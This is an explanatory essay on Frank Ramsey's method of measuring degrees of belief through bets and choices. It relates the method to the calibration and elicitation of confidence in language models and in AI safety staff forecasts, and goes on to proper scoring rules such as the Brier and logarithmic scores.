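# Ramsey's Betting Measure of Belief and the Probabilities Given by AI Systems and Laboratory Staff

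## What it means to measure a degree of belief

A degree of belief, or credence, is how strongly an agent holds a proposition to be true, on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring degrees of belief by the choices people would make based on them, the simplest being a bet. Ramsey had human beings in mind, but researchers now also ask for probabilities from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. AI companies ask their own staff for probabilities when judging how dangerous a model is.

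A user asks a language model how likely its answer to a chemistry problem is to be right, and the model replies "80%". A safety researcher at an AI company gives the same reply when a manager asks how likely the company's next model is to cross a danger threshold, a level of capability at which the company's own rules call for stricter safeguards.

The researcher's case is close to real ones. In early 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, judged that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers. It based this judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluator of AI models. METR noted that one respondent had never directly answered whether the model had less than a 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months.

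The two 80%s differ in how we can check them. The user can give the model a thousand more problems with known answers and count how often it is right. The researcher's 80% is about a single event, and it is compatible with the next model crossing the threshold or not. But before we check either number, we need to know whether it expresses a degree of belief at all. The model may write "80%" because people often do in the text it learned from, and the researcher may mean only "pretty likely". To be a degree of belief, the number has to connect at least with the agent's other degrees of belief and with what the agent does when the answer matters.

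### Belief, value and choice

Decision theory makes the link to action exact. Titelbaum, in *Precise Credences*, a survey of the philosophy of credence, imagines deciding whether to go into the office. A quiet day of writing there has a utility of 100, utility being a number for how much an agent values an outcome. A day lost to construction noise has a utility of 0. The writer is 40% confident that there will be no construction. To get the expected utility of going in, multiply the utility of each outcome by the credence that it will happen, and add:

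0.40 × 100 + 0.60 × 0 = 40

A writer who maximises expected utility stays at home only if a day there is worth more than 40.

An observer who knows the utilities can also work out the credence from the writer's choices. If the writer goes in when a day at home is worth 39 and stays away when it is worth 41, the credence must be about 0.40. A bet can measure credence in the same way, with money in place of utilities. If a ticket pays $100 should the next model cross the threshold, a researcher with a credence of 0.8 ought to value it at $80. The price as a share of the prize, here 0.8, is the researcher's betting quotient. A researcher who says 80% but would happily sell the ticket for $30 does not seem to believe the stated figure.

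"Seems" is needed because the inference depends on the bettor's utilities. As Titelbaum points out, someone may value a first dollar much more than a billionth, and people who dislike risk will not pay the expected value of a gamble. The researcher might also find it distasteful to profit from a dangerous model. Language models raise a more basic problem, since it is an open question whether they have utilities at all.

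Some recent writers on language models set conditions for belief that go beyond any single report. Herrmann and Levinstein, as summarised in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) emphasises prediction, and treats attributing a belief to a model as worthwhile if it helps an observer predict what the model will do in new circumstances.

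### Coherent, calibrated, believed

People who call a probability "good" may mean that it is coherent or calibrated, or that the agent really holds it. A probability can meet any two of these conditions without meeting the third.

Coherence is agreement with the laws of probability, which require, for instance, that the credences in a claim and in its denial add up to 1. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to each of ten claims. Eight are about unrelated matters, and six of those turn out true. The other two are that a certain person will go to the office tomorrow and that the same person will not, so exactly one of them is true. Seven of the ten claims are therefore true, and the forecaster is perfectly calibrated on them. The forecaster may also be sincere, and pay 70 cents for a ticket on each claim that pays $1 if the claim is true. But the tickets on the last two claims together cost $1.40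 and pay $1 whatever happens. Titelbaum uses this sure loss of 40 cents to show what is wrong with incoherent credences.

Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match how often things turn out true, so that about 70% of the things given 70% are true. Suppose a dogmatic doctor gives every first diagnosis a 95% chance of being right and a 5% chance of being mistaken, and would bet at those odds, but is right half the time. The doctor's probabilities add up to 100% and reflect a sincere belief, but 95% is far too high.

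A person can state coherent, calibrated probabilities that are not their own degrees of belief. Suppose a weather presenter reads out a 30% chance of rain from a forecasting service whose figures are coherent and, over a season, calibrated. The presenter has looked at the sky, concluded that it is going to pour, and takes an umbrella. Language models raise this worry more than people do, because they first learn to imitate text. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, cite a warning from earlier researchers that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person.

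Calibration is also a weaker requirement than one might expect. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) make the same point in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* about a model that always states its own overall accuracy. Titelbaum compares two agents who assign probabilities to four claims, two true and two false. One gives 0.5 to all four and is perfectly calibrated. The other gives 1 to both true claims and 0.01 and 0 to the false ones. This second agent is almost perfectly accurate but fails the calibration test, because the only claim given 0.01 is false, and calibration requires 1% of such claims to be true.

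### Ten questions

To measure calibration, researchers need two things for each answer: a confidence and a verdict on whether the answer was right. Say a model answers ten questions. It states 90% for five answers, of which four are right, and 60% for the other five, of which two are right. Accuracy at the 90% level is 80%, a gap of 10 points. Accuracy at the 60% level is 40%, a gap of 20 points. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by how many answers fall at each level:

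ECE = (5/10) × 0.10 + (5/10) × 0.20 = 0.15

A score of zero is perfect. When the stated probabilities vary more, researchers first sort them into bands. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out a weakness of this method, which is that the result depends on where the bands are drawn. Small samples also make the score unstable. One more right answer at the 60% level would lower the 0.15 to 0.05.

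Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. If the right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2, the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

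The same ten answers with different numbers attached show how far apart the two measures are:

| Confidence stated | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on five answers, 60% on five | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 80% on the first five, 40% on the others | 0 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 |

The second row is the same as the first, but with lower probabilities. This removes the calibration error but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the answers are still ranked in the same order. Anyone with a set of past answers can make such a correction. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes one that cut the ECE of models' stated confidence from between 0.16 and 0.27 to about 0.03 or less. It could not improve AUROC, which was between 0.53 and 0.60, not much above chance.

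Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found very poor calibration but useful discrimination. They had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each before attempting it. Across the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the average stated probability was 62%, but the model solved only nine (10%), for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.51. The AUROC was 0.71. The model solved three of the eight problems it rated from 80% to 89%, and two of the 42 it rated from 50% to 59%. A mathematician short of time could use the ranking to decide which problems to try first, but should not rely on the percentages. The AUROC is a rough estimate, because there were only nine successes and some were linked problems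 solved by a single argument.

Calibration also depends on which questions a model is asked, as Matta and colleagues stress, and results vary widely. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 16.9% of the time and its stated confidence averaged 14.9%, so it was slightly underconfident. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time, with a stated confidence of 43%. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions about images, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found all eight of its models overconfident, one by 59.6 points. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the developers' reports on nine recent model families.

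Nobody can compute an ECE or an AUROC from the safety researcher's single forecast of 80%. Both measures require a long record of similar forecasts whose outcomes are known.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

So far the model's confidence has meant the number it writes out. Confidence can also be measured in other ways, which often give different numbers. Keeling and Street illustrate three measures with the question of who directed the film *Fight Club* (David Fincher did).

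The first reading is verbal confidence. When asked how confident it is that Fincher directed the film, the model writes "75%". This method works with any model that takes questions, even if its maker keeps the internals private. But the model picks each piece of text by weighted random choice, so it might answer "90%" if asked again.

Another approach estimates a model's confidence from the spread of its repeated answers. If the model is asked 100 times who directed the film, and it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its confidence in Fincher is taken to be about 40%. But the spread also depends on temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the odds of each answer, so a user can make the same model look sure or unsure by changing it. Keeling and Street allow that the temperature used in training might be a non-arbitrary choice, but they still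 see no established mechanism by which a credence would reliably show up in the spread.

At each step, a language model's output layer computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers can give the model the prompt "Fincher directed *Fight Club*. True or false?" and read off the token probability of "True". For longer answers they combine the probabilities of the tokens, often as a geometric mean so that an answer does not score lower just because it is longer. Strictly, this measures the probability of a string of text rather than of a proposition, which can be worded in many ways.

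*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows how much a token score depends on the text before the answer. Using five open models and four sets of questions, Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the preceding text. The average token score was 0.15 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.73 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Some of the difference presumably comes from wording, since a model given a bare question may be more likely to write a full sentence than a two-word reply. Even so, the two scores cannot both be the model's degree of belief that the same answer is right.

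No single measure of a model's confidence is best in every setting. On the one model that Matta and colleagues studied most closely, the spread of 16 repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.56 for verbal confidence and 0.60 for a true-or-false token probability. The latter two stayed near certainty almost regardless of the answer. When Kim and Kang compared verbal with token confidence, the choice of preceding text reversed which one discriminated better in 8 of 20 settings. The safety researcher has no output layer to inspect, and asking the same question 100 times wouldn't help because the researcher would remember the previous answer. The researcher's degree of belief therefore has to be measured from what they say and do.

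There are three main positions on what these numbers measure. The first, which goes back to Ramsey, is that choices show belief, so an agent's degree of belief is the number that best explains what it picks when something is at stake. The second is that the best way to draw out belief is to score an agent's reports under a rule that gives it the highest expected score for stating its real credence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to do this with 15 models. The third is that belief is an inner state, and that reports and bets are at best evidence of it. Keeling and Street think language models may plausibly have such states, though they call the evidence inconclusive.

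## The view that belief is shown by choice

Ramsey wrote his essay on measuring belief, *Truth and Probability* (1926), but never published it. He died in January 1930, aged 26 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Frank Ramsey*, 2019), and his friend R. B. Braithwaite published the essay in a collection the next year. It began as an answer to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who held that probability is an objective logical relation between propositions, which people can sometimes perceive. Ramsey replied that he perceived no such relations, and he suspected that nobody else did either, since people agreed so little about them. He wanted a logic of partial belief instead. Telling someone to believe something to the extent of two thirds is useless unless we know what a belief of two thirds is, so he first needed a way to measure belief.

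### Feeling and action

The strength of a belief might be measured by how strongly the believer feels conviction. Ramsey rejected this measure because our firmest beliefs often come with no feeling at all; as he wrote, "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". Someone crossing the kitchen is about as sure as anyone can be that the floor will hold, but feels nothing about it.

He also doubted that feelings could be measured in the right units. He thought the only unit for a sensation is the smallest difference a person can notice. On the probability scale, the step from 1/3 to 1/2 is as big as the step from 2/3 to 5/6, but we have no reason to expect the same number of noticeable changes of feeling in each. A belief of 1/3 does have a definite counterpart in action, since it would lead someone to take a bet at 2 to 1. Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*,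 considers this argument hasty. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had published a more careful theory of measuring sensations by noticeable differences in 1921, and Ramsey did not mention it. Wiener's work may answer the objection about units, but it doesn't show how to measure firm beliefs that come with no feeling.

Ramsey took the degree of a belief to be, roughly, how far a person would be prepared to act on it if the occasion arose. Arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it, because it would kill anyone who did. In the same way, Ramsey believed that the earth is round, though he rarely thought about it, because he would act on that belief whenever it mattered. He saw nothing unscientific in measuring something hypothetical, since physicists define the electric intensity at a point as the force that would act on a unit charge placed there.

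People seem to know how sure they are without choosing anything. Ramsey's explanation was that they are often judging how they would act. On this account, the safety researcher's 80% is a prediction about the researcher's own choices, and it can be wrong. The same is true of a language model's written "80%", provided the model makes choices that the figure could predict.

Ramsey compared belief to an electric current, which physicists measured by its effect on a magnetic needle when they could only guess at its nature. Suppes objects that a science of belief should not settle for effects alone, just as the physicist James Clerk Maxwell was not content to leave the current as an unknown cause.

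Ramsey did not expect different ways of measuring a belief to agree exactly. He compared a degree of belief to a time interval, which since Einstein has had no precise meaning until we say how to measure it. He thought that for many purposes we can assume the methods give the same result. That assumption is much riskier with language models, given how far Kim and Kang could move the token score of the same answer.

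### The crossroads

Ramsey's first worked case measures belief without a bet. A traveller at a crossroads does not know the way, but he thinks one of the two roads is probably right and takes it. Someone who could give directions is half a mile away across the fields. The surer the traveller is of his road, the less far he will go to ask, so the greatest distance he would go measures his confidence.

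To put numbers on this, let arriving at the right place be worth 100 to him and arriving at the wrong one 20, and let every 50 yards of detour cost him 1. Suppose he would go 800 yards to ask but no further. The detour costs 16, and after it he is certain to take the right road, so asking is worth 100 − 16 = 84. If he walks on with a degree of belief p that he is right, he expects 100p + 20(1 − p). At the greatest distance he would go, the two are equal:

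100p + 20(1 − p) = 84, so p = 0.80

Ramsey's general formula is p = 1 − f(d) / (r − w), where d is the greatest distance the traveller would go, f(d) is the disadvantage of going that far, r is the value of arriving at the right place and w is the value of arriving at the wrong one. Here p is 1 − 16/80, or 0.8. With the same values, a traveller who was 95% sure would go at most 200 yards, and one with no idea which road was right would go up to 2,000. The man in the fields, at 880 yards, is just too far for our traveller.

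An AI company faces a similar choice when it decides how much longer to test a model before release. The longer its staff would delay release to run a conclusive test, the less sure they are that the model is safe. But nobody can turn that delay into a probability without knowing how bad the staff think a mistake would be.

The traveller's calculation also assumes that he maximises expected utility. Ramsey adopted this as a rough law of psychology, though he admitted that psychologists had by then abandoned the theory behind it, that our desires and opinions completely determine what we do. He thought the law was close enough to the truth for deliberate choices, and still useful in the way Newtonian mechanics is, although we know it to be false. He restated the law by saying that someone who believes a thing to degree 4/5 acts as he would if he had to make the same choice five times and the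 thing were true in four of them.

### What is wrong with bets

Ramsey did not claim to have invented the method of measuring a person's belief by offering them a bet and seeing the lowest odds they will take. He called it the "old-established way" and judged it "fundamentally sound", but too narrow and bound to be inexact. Economists still commonly credit him with the method of reading a probability off a betting quotient. Gerrard (2023), in *Ramsey and Keynes revisited*, calls this the Standard View and traces it through several decades of writing on Keynes.

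Betting is an inexact measure of belief partly because an extra dollar is worth less to people the more money they have. Suppose someone with no other money values sums by their square roots, so that $100 has a utility of 10 and $64 a utility of 8. This person holds a ticket that pays $100 if a certain claim is true, and believes the claim to degree 0.8. The ticket has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so its owner would sell it for as little as $64. An observer who measured the belief by dividing that price by the $100 payout would get 0.64 instead of 0.8.

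Small stakes reduce this error, but then, as Ramsey noted, people may not think the bet worth the bother. Some people enjoy the excitement of betting and others hate it, so the odds they accept reflect both their belief and their feelings about betting, which an observer cannot easily separate. Offering a bet can also change the opinion it is meant to measure, just as a charge placed in an electric field can disturb the field. If a colleague offers to bet the safety researcher that the next model will stay below the threshold, the researcher may well wonder what the colleague knows.

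Measuring belief by money bets is too narrow because people act on countless beliefs that they never bet money on. Ramsey kept the bet as his measure but did not require it to be for money. He thought that "all our lives we are in a sense betting". Someone who goes to the station, for example, is betting that a train will run.

### Measuring value with a coin

A person's choices depend on both what they believe and what they want. In the crossroads example, we could calculate the strength of the traveller's belief because we knew his values. Ramsey had to start without knowing either, so he began by finding one belief whose strength can be seen in a person's choices whatever their values are.

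Ramsey needed an ethically neutral proposition for this, meaning one whose truth or falsity the person does not care about in itself. "Ethically" does not refer to morals here. The usual example is that a coin will land heads.

Suppose that Maya would rather spend Saturday sailing than ironing. We offer her a choice between two arrangements. In one she sails if the coin lands heads and irons if it lands tails, and in the other she irons on heads and sails on tails. If she has no preference between them, her degree of belief in heads must be one half. Writing h for that degree and U for utility, her indifference means that

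h × U(sailing) + (1 − h) × U(ironing) = h × U(ironing) + (1 − h) × U(sailing)

which rearranges to

(2h − 1) × (U(sailing) − U(ironing)) = 0

Since she prefers sailing, the second bracket is not zero. The first must therefore be zero, so h = 1/2 however strongly she prefers sailing.

We can now use the coin to compare differences in value. If Maya is indifferent between "A on heads, D on tails" and "B on heads, C on tails", then U(A) + U(D) = U(B) + U(C), so U(A) − U(B) = U(C) − U(D). We can use these equal differences to build a scale. We call sailing 100 and ironing 0, look for a Saturday that Maya finds exactly as good as a coin toss between them, and call it 50. We then find the points halfway between the ones we have, and repeat until the scale is fine enough.

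| Saturday | Maya finds it exactly as good as | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sailing | (top of the scale) | 100 |
| Museum | a coin toss between sailing and the concert | 75 |
| Walk | a coin toss between the museum and the concert | 62.5 |
| Concert | a coin toss between sailing and ironing | 50 |
| Film | a coin toss between the concert and ironing | 25 |
| Ironing | (bottom of the scale) | 0 |

This is an interval scale, like degrees Celsius. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out that differences on such a scale are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary. So the concert is halfway in value between ironing and sailing, but that does not make it half as good as sailing.

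### From value to belief

With the scale in hand, Ramsey could define a degree of belief in anything. Suppose a person is indifferent between A for certain and a gamble that gives B if p is true and C if it is false. Then

degree of belief in p = (U(A) − U(C)) / (U(B) − U(C))

Let p be the proposition that the town's bridge will reopen by Friday. Maya never uses the bridge and does not care whether it reopens. She values going sailing at 100, visiting the museum at 75 and doing the ironing at 0. She is indifferent between visiting the museum for certain and a gamble in which she goes sailing if the bridge reopens by Friday and does the ironing if it doesn't. Her degree of belief in p is therefore (75 − 0) / (100 − 0) = 0.75.

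Ramsey required every set of prizes to give the same answer. If Maya is also indifferent between the walk for certain and "the museum if the bridge reopens, the film if not", we get (62.5 − 25) / (75 − 25), which is 0.75 again. If another set gave 0.60, then by Ramsey's definition Maya would have no definite degree of belief about the bridge. An experimenter could run the same check on a language model.

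Maya's utilities already reflect how much she values each extra amount of a good thing, so the problem with money no longer arises. A dislike of gambling can still cause a problem. It makes no difference when she compares one coin toss with another, since it counts equally against both. But it can matter when she compares the museum, which is certain, with the gamble on the bridge, because someone who hates suspense might accept a worse Saturday to avoid gambling. Ramsey's answer was that the scale comes from choices involving a half-chance, so we may expect it to suit other chances too. That is reasonable to hope of people, but his method does not guarantee it.

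Belief is harder to measure this way when the agent cares about p itself. Suppose Maya is the safety researcher, and p is the proposition that Friday's test will show the next model to be over the danger threshold. She dreads this result, and the news would lower the value of a day's sailing from 100 to 80. The other values in the table are for a weekend with good news. If she believes p to degree 0.75, then "sailing if p, ironing if not" is worth 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 0 = 60 to her, and she would exchange it for any outcome worth 60. An observer who still used 100 for sailing would put her belief at 60/100 = 0.60.

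Ramsey dealt with this in a footnote, where he required B to include the truth of p and C to include its falsity. B is therefore sailing after bad news, and the formula gives 60/80 = 0.75. At this stage p need not be neutral, as long as the scale was built with a proposition that is.

The footnote requires that outcomes of every value be available both with p and without it. For example, however bad the news about the model is, there must be some weekend good enough to make up for it. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, finds that this assumption contradicts Ramsey's framework, in which the outcomes are complete possible worlds. He removes the contradiction by replacing worlds with ordinary propositions and adopting a principle he calls conditionalism, which holds that nothing is good or bad in all circumstances. For any two propositions, we can therefore imagine conditions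 under which the first would be exactly as welcome as the second.

### What the theorem assumes and leaves unproved

Maya's choices happened to be consistent. A representation theorem is a proof that if a person's choices obey certain rules, or axioms, we can describe that person as having utilities and degrees of belief. Ramsey listed eight. There must be at least one ethically neutral proposition that the person believes to degree one half, and any other such proposition must be interchangeable with it. Someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must be indifferent between A and C, and the same rule applies to equal differences in value. Between any two outcomes there must be another exactly halfway in value, which requires infinitely many outcomes.

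Ramsey derived the laws of probability from his definitions and axioms. For example, "sailing if the bridge reopens, ironing if not" is the same offer as "ironing if the bridge stays shut, sailing if not". The formula therefore gives Maya's belief that the bridge will stay shut as (75 − 100) / (0 − 100) = 0.25, which adds up to 1 with her 0.75 belief that it will reopen. Someone whose beliefs broke the laws would choose differently depending on how the options were worded. Ramsey added that a cunning bettor could make a book against such a person, who would then be sure to lose. Philosophers now call this a Dutch book. Ramsey gave it only one sentence, and the theorem about it is due to Bruno de Finetti.

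Ramsey left out much of the mathematics, saying that to supply it would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". He stated without proof that his axioms let us attach numbers to values. His continuity axiom is only that any progression has a limit, and he gives another axiom only by name. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, also points out that Ramsey announced a further axiom but left it off his list.

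Bradley fills the gap with a theory of measurement that goes back to the German mathematician Otto Hölder. The theory gives the conditions under which an ordering of differences can be represented by numbers, and Bradley restates Ramsey's axioms so that preferences between gambles meet them. Bradley believes Ramsey knew Hölder's work and was relying on it, but Suppes thinks it unlikely that Ramsey knew it.

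Even a complete proof would not show that a rational person must have coherent beliefs. Bradley explains that Ramsey assumed from the start, with little argument, that people value a gamble at its expected utility. Some of the axioms have little appeal to anyone who doubts this. Bradley therefore reads them as the conditions under which we can measure someone's beliefs, and on that reading he thinks the method is still in many ways the best we have. Most economists use the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, whose axioms look more like requirements of reason. But Savage assumed that an outcome is worth the same in all circumstances. Ramsey's method also works when an outcome's value depends on the circumstances, as when someone enjoys hot chocolate on a cold evening but finds it sickly on a hot afternoon.

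The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey raised another objection: Ramsey's method, like the bets Ramsey himself criticized, can change the beliefs it is meant to measure. To find how a person ranks outcomes, Ramsey imagined that we had the power of the Almighty, could convince the person of it, and could then offer whole courses of the world as prizes. Anyone who came to believe that a stranger could make tomorrow's weather depend on a coin would have changed many other beliefs too. Bradley answers that we need not convince anybody, because we can ask people what they would prefer if such options were real. They would then have to introspect about their preferences, but not about their degrees of belief, which Ramsey thought we cannot observe directly.

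This answer makes the method less behavioural than it first seemed. Observing actual choices is, in Bradley's words, "just as applicable to earthworms as to philosophers", but asking about imaginary options requires a subject with language and some self-knowledge. Researchers can easily ask a language model such questions, but its answer is more text, like a stated confidence, and they would still have to show that it expresses a preference.

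### Doing without ethical neutrality

Elliott attacks the axiom that ethically neutral propositions exist, on which the other axioms rest. Ramsey based his definition of ethical neutrality on Ludwig Wittgenstein's early theory that every proposition is built out of independent atomic ones, which few philosophers now accept. Bradley instead defines neutrality without atomic propositions. He calls p neutral if adding either p or its denial to any other proposition compatible with both makes no difference to how much the agent values that proposition.

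Elliott shows that "the coin lands heads" fails this test. Take the proposition "either the coin lands heads and I receive $100,000, or it lands tails and I get kicked in the shins". Combined with heads, it means I receive $100,000, and combined with tails, it means I get kicked in the shins. Hardly anyone would be indifferent between those. We can build a proposition of this kind for anything that might be true or false, so on Bradley's definition nothing of interest is even close to neutral.

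One can get around the example by testing p only against the outcomes that serve as prizes. In Maya's case these are six ways to spend a Saturday, and a coin toss seems neutral enough with respect to them. Elliott replies that Ramsey left his set of outcomes too vague for anyone to tell, and gave no reason to think that neutral propositions exist for most people. This may not matter much to someone who only wants to estimate Maya's beliefs, and Bradley is happy with good approximations. It matters more if the procedure is supposed to define degree of belief, and Elliott asks whether a person for whom nothing is neutral would then have no degrees of belief at all.

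His repair is to use different prizes of equal value where Ramsey used the same prize twice. Suppose Maya cares a good deal whether it rains on Saturday. She values a film on a wet day exactly as much as a picnic on a dry one, and ironing on a wet day exactly as much as weeding on a dry one, which is less. We offer her "the film if it rains, weeding if it is dry" or "ironing if it rains, the picnic if it is dry". Write x for the value of the two pleasant days, y for the value of the two dull ones and z for her degree of belief in rain. If she is indifferent, then

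xz + y(1 − z) = yz + x(1 − z)

and since x and y differ, z must be one half. Rain can now do the work of the coin, although Maya is far from neutral about it.

In exchange, Elliott has to assume there are many equally good outcomes. For any two outcomes, there must be some half-believed proposition, an outcome as good as the first in which it is true, and an outcome as good as the second in which it is false. He grants that this is contentious, but thinks exceptions would be rare and would only leave some values undefined. He also lists idealisations that his version shares with Ramsey's. The observer needs to know infinitely many preferences, and the person's beliefs may change during the questioning. The person also has to choose between complete possible worlds, which no one can take in well enough to compare.

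Elliott's theorem, unlike Ramsey's, also allows for incoherent degrees of belief. Ramsey's procedure can measure only people who are coherent, so by his definition a person with incoherent beliefs has no degrees of belief. Elliott's basic axioms yield a single number between 0 and 1 for each proposition, but the numbers need not obey the laws of probability. If we add the condition that the order in which we state the two halves of a gamble makes no difference, the degrees of belief in p and in its denial must add up to 1, though full coherence requires more. Elliott counts this looseness as an advantage, because ordinary people are probably not coherent. It would also let us say that a language model has real degrees of belief that contradict one another, which Ramsey's definition rules out.

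### How often a habit leads to truth

Nothing so far requires beliefs to agree with the facts. The dogmatic doctor who is always 95% sure and often wrong has definite degrees of belief by Ramsey's measure. In the last part of the essay, Ramsey considered what is wrong with such a person. We want our beliefs to agree with the facts as well as with one another. Ideally, we would believe every truth to degree 1 and every falsehood to degree 0, but he thought that standard suited God better than man.

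The standard Ramsey proposed for human beings applies to habits. Following the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, he held that the mind works by general rules, such as taking any yellow toadstool to be unwholesome. If someone always thinks about yellow toadstools in the same way, Ramsey argued, their best degree of belief that a given one is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. Likewise, our confidence in a vivid memory should match how often memories that feel like that turn out to be right. Forecasters now call this calibration, and it does not depend on anyone's willingness to bet.

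Ramsey remarked that the answer follows from what a degree of belief is, as the crossroads example shows. Suppose the traveller is always 80% sure when a road looks right to him, but such roads are right only 60% of the time. On each of 100 journeys, there is someone to ask 1,000 yards away, and going to ask lowers the value of the journey by 20. Being 80% sure, he will go no further than 800 yards, so he never asks. He reaches the right place 60 times, worth 100 each, and the wrong place 40 times, worth 20 each, for a total of 6,800. Had he been 60% sure, he would have gone up to 1,600 yards, so he would have asked every time and gained 80 per journey, for a total of 8,000. A degree of belief that matches the frequency leads to the choices with the best total over the whole run.

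Someone with a given habit can do no better than match the frequency, but the habit itself may be crude, like that of the forecaster who says "30%" every morning. Suppes regrets that Ramsey came close to asking how the mind forms such habits but then made only general remarks.

On Ramsey's view, we can praise or blame a single opinion only for being true or false. To assess the safety researcher's 80%, we have to judge the habit that produced it, and our assessment depends on which habit we pick. It might be the researcher's way of forecasting this company's models, the researcher's way of forecasting in general, or the way anyone would reason from the same test results.

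Ramsey saw the difficulty and came back to it in notes from 1928. An actual habit may come from misleading experience, so we have to look at the wider habit of forming habits like it. Some situations, such as a rare combination in a card game that people hardly ever play, have too few instances to give a useful proportion. He also imagined knowing the death rate for men of 60, and knowing 20 red-haired men of 60 who had all lived to 70, and asked what he should expect of another red-haired man of 60. He could find no rule for weighing one fact against the other, and said he could only put the evidence before himself and "let it act on my mind".

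## The view that belief is best drawn out by scoring reports

Ramsey's method needed a coin, a scale of Saturdays and several careful comparisons to put Maya's belief about the bridge at 0.75. A weather service that wants a probability of rain every morning has no time for that, so it asks its forecaster for a number. But the forecaster may answer carelessly, or say 90% instead of 70% to sound decisive. One remedy is to score each number at the end of the day with a proper scoring rule, under which the forecaster expects to score best by stating their real degree of belief.

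### Rules that reward honesty

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring a forecast by the square of its error. Write q for the stated probability. The penalty is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't. A forecaster whose real degree of belief in rain is p expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. So the forecaster does best by reporting p.

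In 1952 the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. As a penalty, it is −ln q if it rains and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The expected penalty changes with q at the rate (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), so it falls until q reaches p and then rises, which makes this rule proper too.

It might seem simpler to use the error itself as the penalty, which would be 1 − q if it rains and q if it doesn't. But a forecaster with a belief of 0.7 would then expect a penalty of

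0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q

This keeps falling as q rises, so the best report is 1. The table gives the expected penalty for several reports by the same forecaster.

| Report | Linear | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

The linear score can also favour incoherent answers. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, imagines drawing one ball from an urn of three, coloured red, green and blue. Someone who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 gets a total linear penalty of 4/3. Someone who gives each colour a probability of 0 gets only 1, whichever ball comes out, although one of the three colours is certain to be drawn.

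The Brier score has the opposite effect. The forecaster from earlier gave 0.7 both to a person going to the office tomorrow and to that person not going. One claim will be true and the other false, so the Brier penalties will add up to 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58. If the forecaster had given 0.5 to each, the total would have been 0.50 whatever happened. Bruno de Finetti, who proved the theorem about Dutch books, used this kind of guaranteed loss as a second argument for coherence. In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note that bets and the Brier score lead to the same concept of coherence, and they give conditions under which other strictly proper scores would also work.

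Over a long record, a proper score rewards both calibration and discrimination. The three sets of confidence figures for ten answers in the first section have average Brier penalties of 0.225, 0.20 and 0.24. The second set does best because it is calibrated and also separates strong answers from weak ones. The third is perfectly calibrated but gives every answer 60%, so it does worse than even the overconfident first set, which at least ranks the answers usefully.

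The computer scientist John McCarthy treated scoring as a problem about pay. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described a paper he had written in 1956 about an employer who pays a weatherman according to the probabilities the weatherman states and the weather that follows. McCarthy wanted the pay to lead the weatherman first of all to state his actual probabilities, and also to carry out the experiments that the employer would think worth their cost. The solution amounts to selling the weatherman the business that depends on the weather, along with a fair side bet, so that he gains whatever the business gains from a better forecast.

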